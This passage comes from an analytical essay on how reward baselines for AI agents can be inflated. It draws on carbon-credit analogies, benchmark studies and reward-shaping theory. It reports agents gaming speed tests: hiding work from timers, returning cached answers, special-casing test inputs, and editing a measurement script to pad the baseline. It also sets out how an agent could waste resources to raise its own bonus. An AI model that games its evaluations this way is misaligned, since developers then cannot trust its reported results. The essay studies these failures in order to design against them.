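A correct first answer still adds to the total. If later rewards count at 80 per cent, a wrong first answer gives a higher total only when the bonus weight exceeds 1.25. At a weight of 10, r₁ would be multiplied by −7, so the same bonus that did no harm in SCoRe would strongly reward failing first.

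### The agent's past spending

Suppose a developer sets an agent's baseline at its average token use over five tasks that earn no bonus, then gives it a bonus for every token by which it stays under that baseline on each of the next 20 tasks. If the agent wastes 1,000 tokens on one of the first five tasks, its baseline rises by 200 tokens. Over the next 20 tasks, it earns the bonus on 4,000 tokens that it did not save. Wasting 1,000 tokens on each of the first five tasks would raise that to 20,000.

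This is the rule for electricity customers, M × r / N, with M = 20 events and N = 5 days in the average. But electricity customers pay for the power they waste, while an agent loses reward for wasted tokens only if the developer penalizes token use. Wasting tokens would lower the agent's total reward only if the penalty per token in tasks that earn no bonus were more than four times the bonus per token.

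The developer could instead reward every task and set the baseline to the average token use of the previous five. An extra token would reduce the agent's bonus on the current task by one token's worth and raise its bonus on each of the next five tasks by a fifth of that. These effects cancel out, so the agent gains nothing by wasting tokens or by saving them. The factory whose baseline was always last year's emissions had almost the same problem.

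Whether training teaches an agent to exploit either rule depends on what counts as an episode. If each task is its own episode, the bonus on task 6 never counts towards the reward for what the agent did on task 1. It does if the developer trains the agent on all 25 tasks as a single episode, which is a natural choice for an agent meant to work through a long queue of jobs.

Developers often discount later rewards, which weakens the incentive to inflate the baseline. If each task counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, an agent that wastes 1,000 tokens on the last unrewarded task earns the bonus on about 3,600 tokens. With the discount factor of 0.4 that Baronio and colleagues used between turns, it earns the bonus on only about 130, which is still a gain if wasting tokens doesn't otherwise reduce its reward.

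Huang and colleagues use an agent's past in a way that is much harder to inflate. HAPO's baseline, h, is the length of the shortest correct answer the model has yet given to the same question. For a correct answer, the length reward is

cos(π/2 × L / h)

with a lower limit of −0.7. It is zero for an answer as long as the baseline, and approaches 1 for very short answers. In their example, the first correct answer has 500 tokens, which sets h at 500. A later correct answer of 167 tokens earns 0.87 and becomes the new baseline. Once the model has given a correct answer, no amount of waste can raise h. Huang and colleagues mention that developers could use the mean or median instead, but then long answers could raise the baseline.

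The CDM's cut-off ratio likewise used the lowest of three years, which limited how far plants could inflate it. But a baseline that only falls can give an agent a reason to hold back savings, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose the baseline h is 500 tokens and the model can already answer in 125. If it does so at once, it earns 0.92, and then nothing for repeating the answer. If it first gives an answer of 250 tokens and later one of 125, it earns 0.71 twice, or 1.41 in total. HAPO does not teach models to hold back savings, because it scores each encounter with a question separately, and within one encounter the shortest correct answer always earns the most.

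### The agent's own estimate or plan

An agent has to waste at least some resources to inflate a baseline based on its past spending. If the baseline is the agent's own estimate of what a task will require, the agent can inflate it by writing a larger number. An agent that expects to use 5,000 tokens could declare 50,000 and collect a bonus on the 45,000-token difference. The estimate and the bonus belong to the same episode, so the training program credits the reward to the exaggeration without any special arrangement. A bonus for finishing below one's own estimate therefore meets all three conditions.

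In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a model to declare a token budget before it answers. Part of the reward depends on how closely the answer's length matches that budget, and the model is not rewarded for large savings. If the permitted margin is 20 per cent and the model declares 1,000 tokens, a correct answer scores highest at 800 tokens and lowest below 800 or above 1,200. Doubling both the budget and the answer's length leaves this part of the reward unchanged.

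Li and colleagues encourage smaller budgets by penalising any budget larger than the number of tokens the original model used to answer the question correctly. This ceiling is fixed, but it doesn't exist for questions the original model got wrong. On those questions, the model being trained can declare a budget of any size, though a larger one doesn't increase its reward. The method shortened answers to mathematics problems by 61 per cent on average.

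Current models may be more likely to underestimate the resources they need than to overestimate them. *BAGEN* (2026) interrupted agents during a puzzle and asked how many more tokens they would need. Most models predicted too few more often than too many. However, they had nothing to gain from a high number, so the result does not show what they would declare if a high estimate increased their reward.

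An agent's plan can also serve as a baseline. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among several other agents. Part of its reward was for working faster than a serial baseline, in which the parts of the job run one after another.

An orchestrator can inflate the serial baseline if the developer calculates it from whatever tasks the orchestrator creates. For example, suppose a job takes one agent ten minutes. If the orchestrator adds three pointless ten-minute tasks and runs all four at once, it completes 40 minutes of work in ten and appears to have made the job four times as fast. The review warns of this padding and explains that Kimi's developers gradually reduced the weight of the speed reward to zero during training so that the finished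 orchestrator would not be rewarded for padding. The company has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training or tell how much padding occurred during it.

### How the incentive can cross episodes

In several of these designs, inflating the baseline goes unrewarded only because the training program does not credit later gains to the earlier waste that made them possible. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would increase the total reward but the agent learns as if it would not. They show that seemingly harmless changes to training can reveal such an incentive.

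In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by half a point and adds one point to its next reward, whichever action it takes next. This has the same structure as wasting tokens to raise a later baseline. The researchers credited each action only with its immediate reward, so the agent should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

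They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of an agent side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents now often learned to cooperate, particularly when the population was large and replacements were frequent. No individual action received credit for a later reward, but copies that happened to cooperate accumulated higher rewards, so more of them survived.

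Krueger and colleagues found that cooperation could come from Q-learning as well as from selection between copies. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although its estimates covered only immediate rewards. An agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so its current reward includes the extra point from last time, and it wrongly attributes that point to its current action. Something similar could happen to an agent whose baseline is set from its past spending. If it is habitually wasteful, its baseline and bonuses are high, and it may learn to associate waste with bonuses.

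Krueger and colleagues tested a countermeasure in which the copies continually swap places, so that each one leaves the benefits of its actions to another. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender. All these experiments used very small learning systems, some with a single adjustable number. They show that the incentive can cross episodes, but they don't measure how often it does in language models.

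Developers of language models do select between versions, however. They compare training runs, adjust settings and choose which saved copy to keep. What this selection favours depends on the source of the baseline:

| Source of the baseline | Can waste or failure raise it? | What gets the credit in ordinary training | What selection by average reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (price per token) | No | – | Lower spending |
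| Frozen model, reference program or random budget | No | – | Lower spending |
| Mean of answers to the same question | Yes | The other answers | Neither long nor short answers |
| First attempt, with a weight above 1 | Yes | The second attempt, unless later rewards count towards the first | Failing first |
| Mean of past tasks | Yes | Later tasks, unless all the tasks form one episode | Waste in the baseline period |
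| Agent's own estimate or plan | Yes | The estimate or plan | Exaggeration and padding |

Kumar and colleagues kept the saved copy of each model that had the highest reward in training. This is harmless if that reward counts only correct answers, but it can favour a worse copy if the reward includes the improvement bonus. Suppose two copies both get 64 per cent of second attempts right, but one gets 60 per cent of first attempts right and the other gets 50 per cent. If the bonus has a weight of 10, the better copy averages 0.60 + 0.64 + 10 × (0.64 − 0.60) = 1.64, and the worse one averages 0.50 + 0.64 + 10 × (0.64 − 0.50) = 2.54. The developer would keep the worse copy, even though training never credited the bonus to first attempts.

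### Agents that can read the rule

A deployed agent can discover the incentive without training if it is told how the bonus works. Suppose a company tells an agent that its first five jobs will set its baseline, and that it should maximise its savings score over the next 20. The agent can work out that extra spending on the first five jobs will raise the score. Whether it overspends then depends on whether it makes that calculation and whether it takes the instruction to mean the score itself or the real savings behind it, regardless of how its training assigned credit.

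Agents can learn to follow spending rules in their instructions. Lamb and colleagues trained models that learned to adapt their use of resources to the budget they were given, including budgets that had not appeared in training. Before training, the same models struggled to succeed within a budget even when told how much remained. The models were small, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and had no way to raise their budgets, so the experiment does not show whether agents would exploit such a rule.

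An agent may infer the baseline rule even if its instructions do not mention a baseline period, provided it can see records of how the company calculated earlier bonuses or read the program that calculates them. An agent that keeps notes between jobs can also connect a high bonus with its earlier spending, much as PJM's customers may have learned which days to choose.

A contract that pays an AI vendor a share of its client's savings would create the same incentive. Suppose the vendor runs the client's agents, the baseline is the average monthly computing bill over the first three months, and the vendor receives 20 per cent of any savings for the following year. If the vendor wastes $30,000 of computing in one of those three months, the baseline rises by $10,000 a month and the vendor receives an extra $24,000 over the year. The vendor gains only because the client pays for the wasted computing.

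## What AI agents have done when scored on speed or savings

Knowing that a reward would pay for baseline inflation does not tell us whether agents inflate baselines. Most of the evidence comes from programming tests that score an agent on how much faster it makes a piece of software. The usual score is

speedup = baseline time / new time

A high speedup score can come from a real improvement, a baseline that is too slow or a false measurement. If the original program takes 60 seconds and the agent's version takes 30, the speedup is 2. If the agent's version still took 60 seconds, it would also score 2 if the evaluator used a baseline of 120 seconds, or if the timer stopped after 30 seconds while the program was still running.

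A speedup divides B by E, while the carbon-credit formula subtracts E from B, so faking the new time raises a speedup more than inflating the baseline does. Under the carbon-credit formula, a plant with a baseline and emissions of 100 tonnes gets paid for 99 tonnes if it falsely reports emissions of 1 tonne. Adding 99 tonnes to its baseline would earn the same. If a program has a baseline of 100 seconds and still takes 100 seconds, making it appear to take 1 second gives a speedup of 100. To get that score by changing the baseline, the agent would have to raise it to 10,000 seconds. This may be one reason why far more of the documented cases involve the new time than the baseline. Another is that evaluators usually supply the baseline.

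### Baselines that evaluators set too slow

KernelBench is a set of 250 problems in which a model rewrites calculations that AI software performs on graphics chips. Each problem comes with a working version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and that version's running time is the baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this baseline was slower than what people use in practice. Recent Nvidia chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices, and PyTorch uses these circuits for ordinary 32-bit numbers if the user turns on a setting. The benchmark left it off, so a model could appear to beat PyTorch just by writing a program that used the circuits.

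Zhang and colleagues turned the setting on and made the correctness tests stricter. The original tests used only numbers between 0 and 1, and the new ones also multiplied those numbers by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A program that failed any of these tests no longer counted.

In a May 2026 test, seven models had five attempts at each problem, and only the fastest correct program counted. Under the original rules, GPT-5.5, the best model, averaged a speedup of 1.43 over PyTorch. With both corrections, its average fell to 0.88, so its programs typically took about 14 per cent longer than PyTorch.

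| Model | Average speedup with both corrections | Problems on which it beat PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 41% |

On problems that chain several operations together, the faster baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the stricter tests lowered it only to 0.85. On single operations, many of which involve no matrix multiplication, the stricter tests cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and adding the faster baseline lowered it to 0.90. Across the whole benchmark, the faster baseline at least halved one or more models' speedups on 59 problems, and the stricter tests caught a faulty program on 35.

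The benchmark designers, not the models, chose the slow baseline. This is over-crediting without baseline inflation, much like the forecasts that credited forest projects with reductions the Brazilian government had achieved. Even the corrected baseline is lenient, because it does not use PyTorch's own compiler, which combines operations automatically.

In three of the problems, the original program did a long calculation whose result was always zero, so a program that returned zero immediately was correct for every input and scored between 30 and 200. Zhang and colleagues removed these problems.

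The choice of baseline matters just as much on larger tasks. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gave agents two hours to set up a server that runs a language model as fast as possible on one chip. The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged a speedup of 8.08 over the baseline, a simple PyTorch server. But vLLM, free software made for this purpose, reached 4.05 with its default settings. Measured against that, the agent's speedup would be about 2. An automated search through vLLM's settings, also limited to two hours, reached 11.53.

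*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made its baselines slow on purpose by adapting open-source programs and inserting inefficiencies for agents to find. The seven combinations of model and agent software it tested achieved average speedups of 3.1 to 9.9 times. These figures measure how well agents repair planted faults, and are a poor guide to how much faster agents could make ordinary software.

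### Programs that escaped the timer

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on KernelBench with speedup as the reward. The timer tracked only the chip's main queue. The model learned to write programs that put calculations in extra queues, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. Of the 250 programs it produced, 82 did this, which created a false overall speedup of 18x.

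The model found other tricks too:

- Some programs returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the evaluator checked the answer, after the timer had stopped.
- Some reduced the size of the problem.
- Some stored an earlier answer and returned it when a new input occupied the same place in memory. The correctness test should have caught this, but the old answer was occasionally close enough to pass.

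All of these tricks lower the new time without changing the baseline. Training could easily reinforce them because each program's reward depended on its own measured speed.

Instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop the timing trick. Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every queue and checked that each program had really produced its output. They also had a second model examine any sudden jump in reward, using a growing list of known tricks, and capped extreme rewards so that one implausible result could not dominate training.

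Li and colleagues also ran the original program and the model's version in random order. Whichever program runs second tends to benefit from a chip that has already warmed up, so always running the original first would have made the baseline too slow. With these measures, the model's average speedup was 3.12x and its median 1.42x. Part of that gain may still come from KernelBench's slow default baseline.

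Agents can find such tricks without being trained on the task. *INFERENCEBENCH* used an AI judge to inspect 180 runs from April 2026, and the judge flagged 11 for cheating. The evaluators checked 50 runs by hand and found that the judge had missed one violation and wrongly flagged none.

Two of the models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.2, independently found the same trick when asked to minimise the time before the server sent its first piece of text. Their servers sent a single space before reading the prompt. This took less than 3 milliseconds, compared with 840 for the baseline, and would have scored more than 280. The servers then answered the prompt properly, so an accuracy test could not detect the trick.

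In another run, GPT-5.3 Codex submitted a server that appeared to produce 118 million tokens a second, which is physically impossible on that chip. The server answered 122 of 500 test questions correctly, just above the pass mark of 121.6. The evaluators gave every flagged run a speedup of 1, which means no improvement.

Giving agents more time did not reliably help. *INFERENCEBENCH* tested three Claude models with up to eight hours instead of two, and the two stronger ones did slightly worse, partly because more runs ended in failure or cheating.

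### Programs that did less work

In other cases the timer was accurate but the program had not done the job. One KernelBench problem asks for a faster version of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The original test used only positive numbers, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input untouched if it had exactly the dimensions used in the test, which gave a 374-fold speedup. For any other dimensions, the program did the calculation properly.

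The check on dimensions is strong evidence that the program was written for the test, because an honest mistake would have affected inputs of every size. Other failures under the stricter tests were ordinary errors. For example, GPT-5.5 also used a quick variance formula that becomes inaccurate with larger numbers.

The models that wrote the programs could target the test because their prompt included the code that generated its inputs. After applying both corrections, Zhang and colleagues had two AI models review the 453 programs that still beat PyTorch, and confirmed four more tricks by hand. When they removed the test inputs from the prompt and had the models write new programs, none of those tricks still worked.

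Cui and colleagues identified seven shortcuts in their first round of tests, with apparent speedups as high as 492.8x. In several cases the agent worked out how the test used the program, then made the program produce the expected answers without doing the general calculation. Another agent substituted a different file for the program it was supposed to build, and the researchers discarded the apparent 110x speedup. They reran the other six cases with explicit rules against shortcuts, and the speedups ranged from about 1x to 13x.

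Shortcuts appeared most often in agents using GPT-5.5, and one appeared in an agent using Kimi K2.6. None were found in the GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro runs examined, but a single expert reviewed only the suspicious cases. The line between a shortcut and good engineering can also be unclear. A company that always processes the same kind of data may want a program specialised for it, but a benchmark of general skill should not reward one.

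The main experiments in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) concern passing tests, not speed. In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Instead, it wrote a 2,900-line table of answers to the tests it could see. The table passed 97 per cent of those tests and none of the hidden ones.

An earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix, does measure speed. Agents optimised single calculations for 43 KernelBench tasks, and the researchers then used the optimised versions to train complete AI models. In 73.8 per cent of cases, the calculation became faster on its own but the full training run did not. The gap between the share of tasks with apparent gains and the share with real ones grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds of optimisation to 57.8 after 100.

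Zhao and colleagues count all these cases as reward hacking, but many may involve no cheating. If a calculation takes 2 per cent of a training run, doubling its speed shortens the run by only 1 per cent, which random variation could hide. The figure also includes programs that worked on their own but failed in the larger system. It is stronger evidence that a narrow speed test overstates useful gains than that agents deliberately exploited the test.

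### Real improvements

Agents also made software faster by legitimate means. GPT-5.5 wrote a version of GELU, another common function in AI models, that ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch's and passed all the stricter tests. PyTorch read and wrote the data at each of the function's seven steps, while the new program read the data once, did all seven steps and then wrote the result.

Zhang and colleagues found further evidence of real gains when they repeated their tests with 16-bit numbers. PyTorch uses the special matrix circuits for 16-bit numbers by default, so the models could gain nothing by turning them on. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on chains of operations and 1.12 times on complete AI models, but was still slower on single operations, at 0.90 times.

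The same model wrote the GELU and ReLU programs, and both were tested under the same rules. A high score from a capable model is therefore weak evidence of either skill or cheating until someone examines how the program works. The size of the score can help reviewers choose which programs to examine first, but it is not enough to identify cheating, because the real gain of 8.5 on GELU is larger than many false ones.

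### An agent that changed the baseline

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes the clearest example of an agent raising its own baseline. The agent was asked to make a matrix multiplication program run four times as fast. It barely changed the program and instead edited the script that measured the speedup, adding 50 milliseconds to the baseline and cutting the timed runs from ten to two. The script reported a speedup of 5.1 times, but a factor of 4.7 came from the edits, so the real speedup was about 1.09 times.

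A small addition to the baseline can greatly increase the apparent speedup when the program is fast. If the original takes 13.5 milliseconds and the new version takes 12.4, the true speedup is 1.09. Adding 50 milliseconds to the baseline raises it to 63.5 and the apparent speedup to 5.1.

According to the appendix that contains it, this example is a synthetic reconstruction of a pattern that recurred across runs, although the main text calls the excerpts verbatim. It is reasonable evidence that agents edited measurement scripts, but not that any agent added exactly 50 milliseconds or reached exactly 5.1. Thaman also cites METR, which evaluates AI models, as having reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 in tasks involving time or measurement.

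The benchmark covers much more than speed, with tasks in data processing, log analysis, file reconstruction and performance optimisation. It counts a run as an exploit if the agent takes a forbidden shortcut. Tampering with the evaluation accounted for 19 per cent of exploits. More common exploits included skipping required steps and copying answers from files that were not part of the task. The harder versions of the tasks take more work to complete honestly but offer the same opportunities to cheat.

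| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
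| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Performance optimisation produced the most exploits overall. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share the same initial training, but R1-Zero then learned mainly through reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples. The large difference in their exploit rates fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but their later training differed in other ways too.

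Small differences in the table mean little. Thaman ran each model on ten instances of each kind of task. Even if all six steps of a task count separately, one exploit would be 1.7 per cent of a model's results for that kind of task, yet several models have rates below 1 per cent. It is safer to read the lowest figures as "rare" than as exact rates.

Making the tests harder to manipulate reduced exploits much more than it reduced success:

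| Protection | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names or codes | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files that reveal answers | 4.1% |
| Grader and its files out of the agent's reach | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Agents completed 83.2 per cent of tasks without the four protections and 82.8 per cent with them, so they evidently did not need the exploits to succeed at most tasks. Thaman expects the protections to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

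### Tampering and real waste

The HFC-23 plants produced real gas and the paper mills in Maine bought real electricity, so an accurate meter would have shown the same baseline. The agent in Thaman's example only changed a measurement. Its closest counterparts in the carbon market are the Russian plants, which may have reported waste that never existed.

Rumford had to spend about $120,000 to raise its baseline, but an agent can edit a script with almost no effort, so even a tiny reward can make cheating worthwhile. Of the three conditions for training to teach baseline inflation, the one about cost is nearly always met.

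An evaluator can defeat tampering by keeping the measurement script out of the agent's reach or by timing the original program again. Neither remedy would have stopped the paper mills, so investigators had to ask why the managers ran their generators as they did.

An agent's written reasoning can help answer such questions, as emails did in the Rumford case. In Thaman's tests, among models that showed their reasoning, 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. Anyone who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed the other 28 per cent.

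These studies cannot show whether agents would create real waste to raise a baseline, because none of them sets the baseline from an agent's own past spending. In the speed tests, evaluators supply the program or server used as the baseline. One group of Thaman's tasks comes closer because the agent starts by timing the original program, but only the grader's timings count towards the score, so a deliberately slow first run would earn the agent nothing.

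A direct test would give agents five tasks that set their baseline, followed by 20 with a bonus for using fewer tokens than that baseline. A second group would do the same tasks with a fixed baseline. If the first group used more tokens on the first five tasks without doing better work, that would be evidence of waste. Researchers would also need to vary what the agents knew about the rule and whether training credited later bonuses to earlier tasks, since either could cause the extra token use.

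## Reward designs under which created waste earns nothing

Russell and Norvig (1995) warn in *Artificial Intelligence* that a clever cleaning robot rewarded for each unit of dirt it removes would carry in a load every morning and quickly clean it up to raise its score. They would rather measure how clean the floor is, but concede that this is harder than weighing the dirt. The HFC-23 credits had the same flaw, because plants earned money for each tonne of gas they destroyed and were charged nothing for producing it.

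Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

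### Bonuses that cancel out

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward, the agent gains 2 points by stepping forward and still loses 1 by stepping back. Each round trip between two positions then earns it 1 point, so an agent with unlimited time does better by never reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step back, the agent loses 2 points per round trip, as it did without the bonus.

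Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general rule. Let Φ be any function that gives each state of the world a score, and let γ be the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer can add

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policy is best. Over two steps, the bonuses add up to

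[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

and the state in the middle drops out. Over a whole run, only the scores of the first and last states remain. The agent cannot change where it starts, and the rule gives the final state a score of zero, so the total bonus is the same whatever the agent does.

Suppose Φ is minus the number of units of dirt on the floor and γ is 0.9. The floor is clean, and the robot dumps 10 units and cleans them up:

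| | Point per unit removed | Bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: dumps 10 units | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 |
| Step 2: cleans them up | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 10 |
| Total, with step 2 counted at 90% | 9 | −9 + 9 = 0 |

Ng and his co-authors also showed that, unless the designer knows more about the task, the only other safe change is rescaling the whole reward.

The cancellation that makes the bonus safe also prevents it from rewarding efficiency. If the floor starts with 10 units of dirt, a robot that cleans them at once earns a bonus of 10. A robot that never cleans earns 1 point at every step, which at a discount factor of 0.9 also adds up to 10. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the bonus has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of what its actions are worth. The bonus can guide the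 robot's exploration, but the developer still has to reward the clean floor itself.

A developer can do that by dropping the rule about the final state and, for simplicity, the discount. The robot then pays for every unit it dumps and earns a point for every unit it removes, so its total is the net change in dirt. For an HFC-23 plant, the same rule would charge for each tonne formed and pay for each tonne destroyed. At a price of p per tonne, the plant would receive

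p × (destroyed − formed) = −p × released

which is a level price on the gas it releases. A plant that forms 300 tonnes and burns all of them would receive nothing, instead of $35.1 million.

### When waste in the baseline period is free

The robot gains nothing by dumping dirt because it loses reward as soon as it does so. Most of the schemes in which participants inflated their baselines had no such penalty during the baseline period. A bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would not help, because it leaves the best policy unchanged even when that policy is to inflate the baseline. The developer needs a penalty that the agent cannot later recover.

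Return to the agent whose baseline is its average token use on N tasks, and which then earns r for every token it saves on each of M later tasks. If it uses X tokens in total on the baseline tasks and Y on the later ones, its bonus is

r × (M × X/N − Y)

Now add a charge of c for every token in the baseline tasks. The total becomes

(M × r/N − c) × X − r × Y

Waste in the baseline period earns nothing once c, the charge per baseline token, reaches M × r/N. With five baseline tasks (N) and 20 later ones (M), that is 4r. Charging only r, the rate for later tasks, would leave the agent a gain of 3r on every token it wasted in the baseline period. At exactly 4r, the agent has no reason to waste or save baseline tokens. Raising the charge to 5r makes the total −r × (X + Y), so every token in both periods is charged at r.

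The charge has to match the later bonuses that training credits to the baseline tasks. If each task is its own episode, training credits none, and a charge of 4r would push the agent to cut corners on those tasks.

The charge is useless in a voluntary scheme because it takes back the whole payment for the baseline. The Lincoln mill would have owed about 25 times the rebate on every megawatt-hour it bought in its first five days, including its ordinary purchases, and would never have joined. A regulator could charge only for use above an independent figure, but that figure would then become the baseline. Developers training an agent have more freedom because the agent cannot decline to take part.

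### A level price on all use

If the developer penalizes every token from the start, the agent has no baseline to raise. The climate policy counterpart is a tax on emissions, which companies resist because they lose the payment pB. With agents, the difficulty is setting a penalty that suits both easy and hard tasks.

A level price also lets the agent save tokens by doing worse work. Suppose an accepted program earns 1 point and the agent loses 0.05 points per thousand tokens. Testing the program takes 3,000 tokens, which loses 0.15 points, and raises the chance that it works from 70 to 95 per cent. If the grader catches every fault, testing adds 0.25 points to the expected reward, so the agent does it. If the grader catches only half the faults, testing raises the chance of acceptance from 85 to 97.5 per cent and adds only 0.125 points, so the agent skips it. A fixed baseline would not change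 this calculation, because the agent would still lose the same number of points for each additional token.

The price also applies only to what the developer measures. If nobody counts the tokens an outside service uses, an agent can appear to save tokens by passing work to that service.

### A limit set by the hardware

An external benchmark avoids inflation by setting a baseline the agent can't change, as the CDM's 1 per cent ceiling on waste ratios did for refrigerant plants. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which Nvidia published in March, sets such a baseline for AI agents from the limits of a computer chip. In each of its 235 problems, an agent speeds up a calculation taken from a real AI model.

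For each problem, a tool called SOLAR works out how long the chip needs for the arithmetic at full speed and how long it needs to move the data. The longer of the two is the limit. In one example, moving 126 megabytes takes about 0.016 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.06, so the limit is 0.06 milliseconds. The score is

score = (T_b − T_limit) / ((T − T_limit) + (T_b − T_limit))

where T is the new program's time and T_b is the time of a baseline program. If the limit is 50 and the baseline is 100, a program that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that reaches the limit scores 1.

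Unlike a speedup, the limit shows how much room for improvement remains. A program can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware requires. *SOLAR* (2026) reports that PyTorch takes an average of 4.3 times the limit on KernelBench's single operations and 54.6 times on its complete models.

The score still depends on a software baseline. If T_b rose from 100 to 150, the program that takes 75 would score 0.8 instead of 0.67. The agents under test cannot raise the baseline, because Nvidia selects the baseline programs and keeps them secret. But Nvidia may replace them as faster ones appear, so a good submission now could make high scores harder to earn later, which is a mild form of the ratchet effect.

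Lin and colleagues produced the baseline programs with AI agents of their own. These agents submitted roughly 4,000 programs, and the checks flagged 589 of them, or 14.5 per cent, for reward hacking:

| What the program did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task called for | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
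| Put work in queues that the timer did not track | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored the correct answer and returned it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other tricks | 29 | 0.7% |

These tricks change T, the measured time, and leave the baseline and the limit alone, so even a perfect baseline would not protect that measurement. If the checks had missed the tricks, some of the false times could have become baselines that no program could match without cheating. People therefore review every candidate baseline by hand.

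The most common trick was to cut quality. A program that uses 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones does run faster, but its answers are less exact. Lin and colleagues allow this if the answers stay within a tight tolerance, because some calculations do not need the extra precision. Whether such a program counts as efficient or as cheating therefore depends on the tolerance chosen.

A hardware limit can help expose false measurements, because a program that appears to beat it triggers an audit. The audit may also find an error in the limit, since SOLAR considers only the size of the data and a program could legitimately exploit patterns in the values. But the limit catches only extreme cases. According to *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a perfect program would run about 10 times as fast as the baseline on ordinary calculations and 38 times as fast on those with very low-precision numbers, so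 an agent could fake a fivefold speedup on a typical problem without triggering an audit.

The other defences have drawbacks. Lin and colleagues ban the use of several queues at once, which stops programs from hiding work but also rules out some legitimate improvements. *CANN Bench* (2026), which also compares programs with hardware limits, has to guard against agents that pass the work to an existing library or to the computer's main processor. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead runs each program inside a complete AI system, where hidden work either adds to the measured time or spoils the output.

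### How the reference changes the ranking

Someone has to choose the baseline, even if no agent can influence it. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 32 scientific programs to speed up. The reward is the share of the original running time that an agent saves, so doubling the speed earns 0.5. A private test times the original and new versions alternately, so the agent cannot slow down the original.

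Some of the original programs had poor settings. Liu and colleagues tried a fixed recipe that changed how the programs were compiled and run but not their code. It made little difference to most of them but ran GROMACS, a molecular simulator, 2.23 times as fast. The versions by GPT-6 Astra ran 2.18 to 2.21 times as fast, so changing the settings alone was enough to match the agent's whole gain on that program. Crediting the agent with that gain resembles giving carbon credits for reductions that would have happened anyway.

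When Liu and colleagues used the recipe's times as the baseline, the 16 agents' scores fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points out of 100. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from 40.1 to 37.7 and fell behind GLM-5.3, which dropped from 39.7 to 38.3. Scoring the same programs again can move a result by about 1.5 points, so this change in order is weak evidence of which model is better.

The ranking changed more when they compared each agent with the best result that any agent had achieved on the task. In an earlier version of the benchmark, with 12 agents, Kimi K3 moved in both directions:

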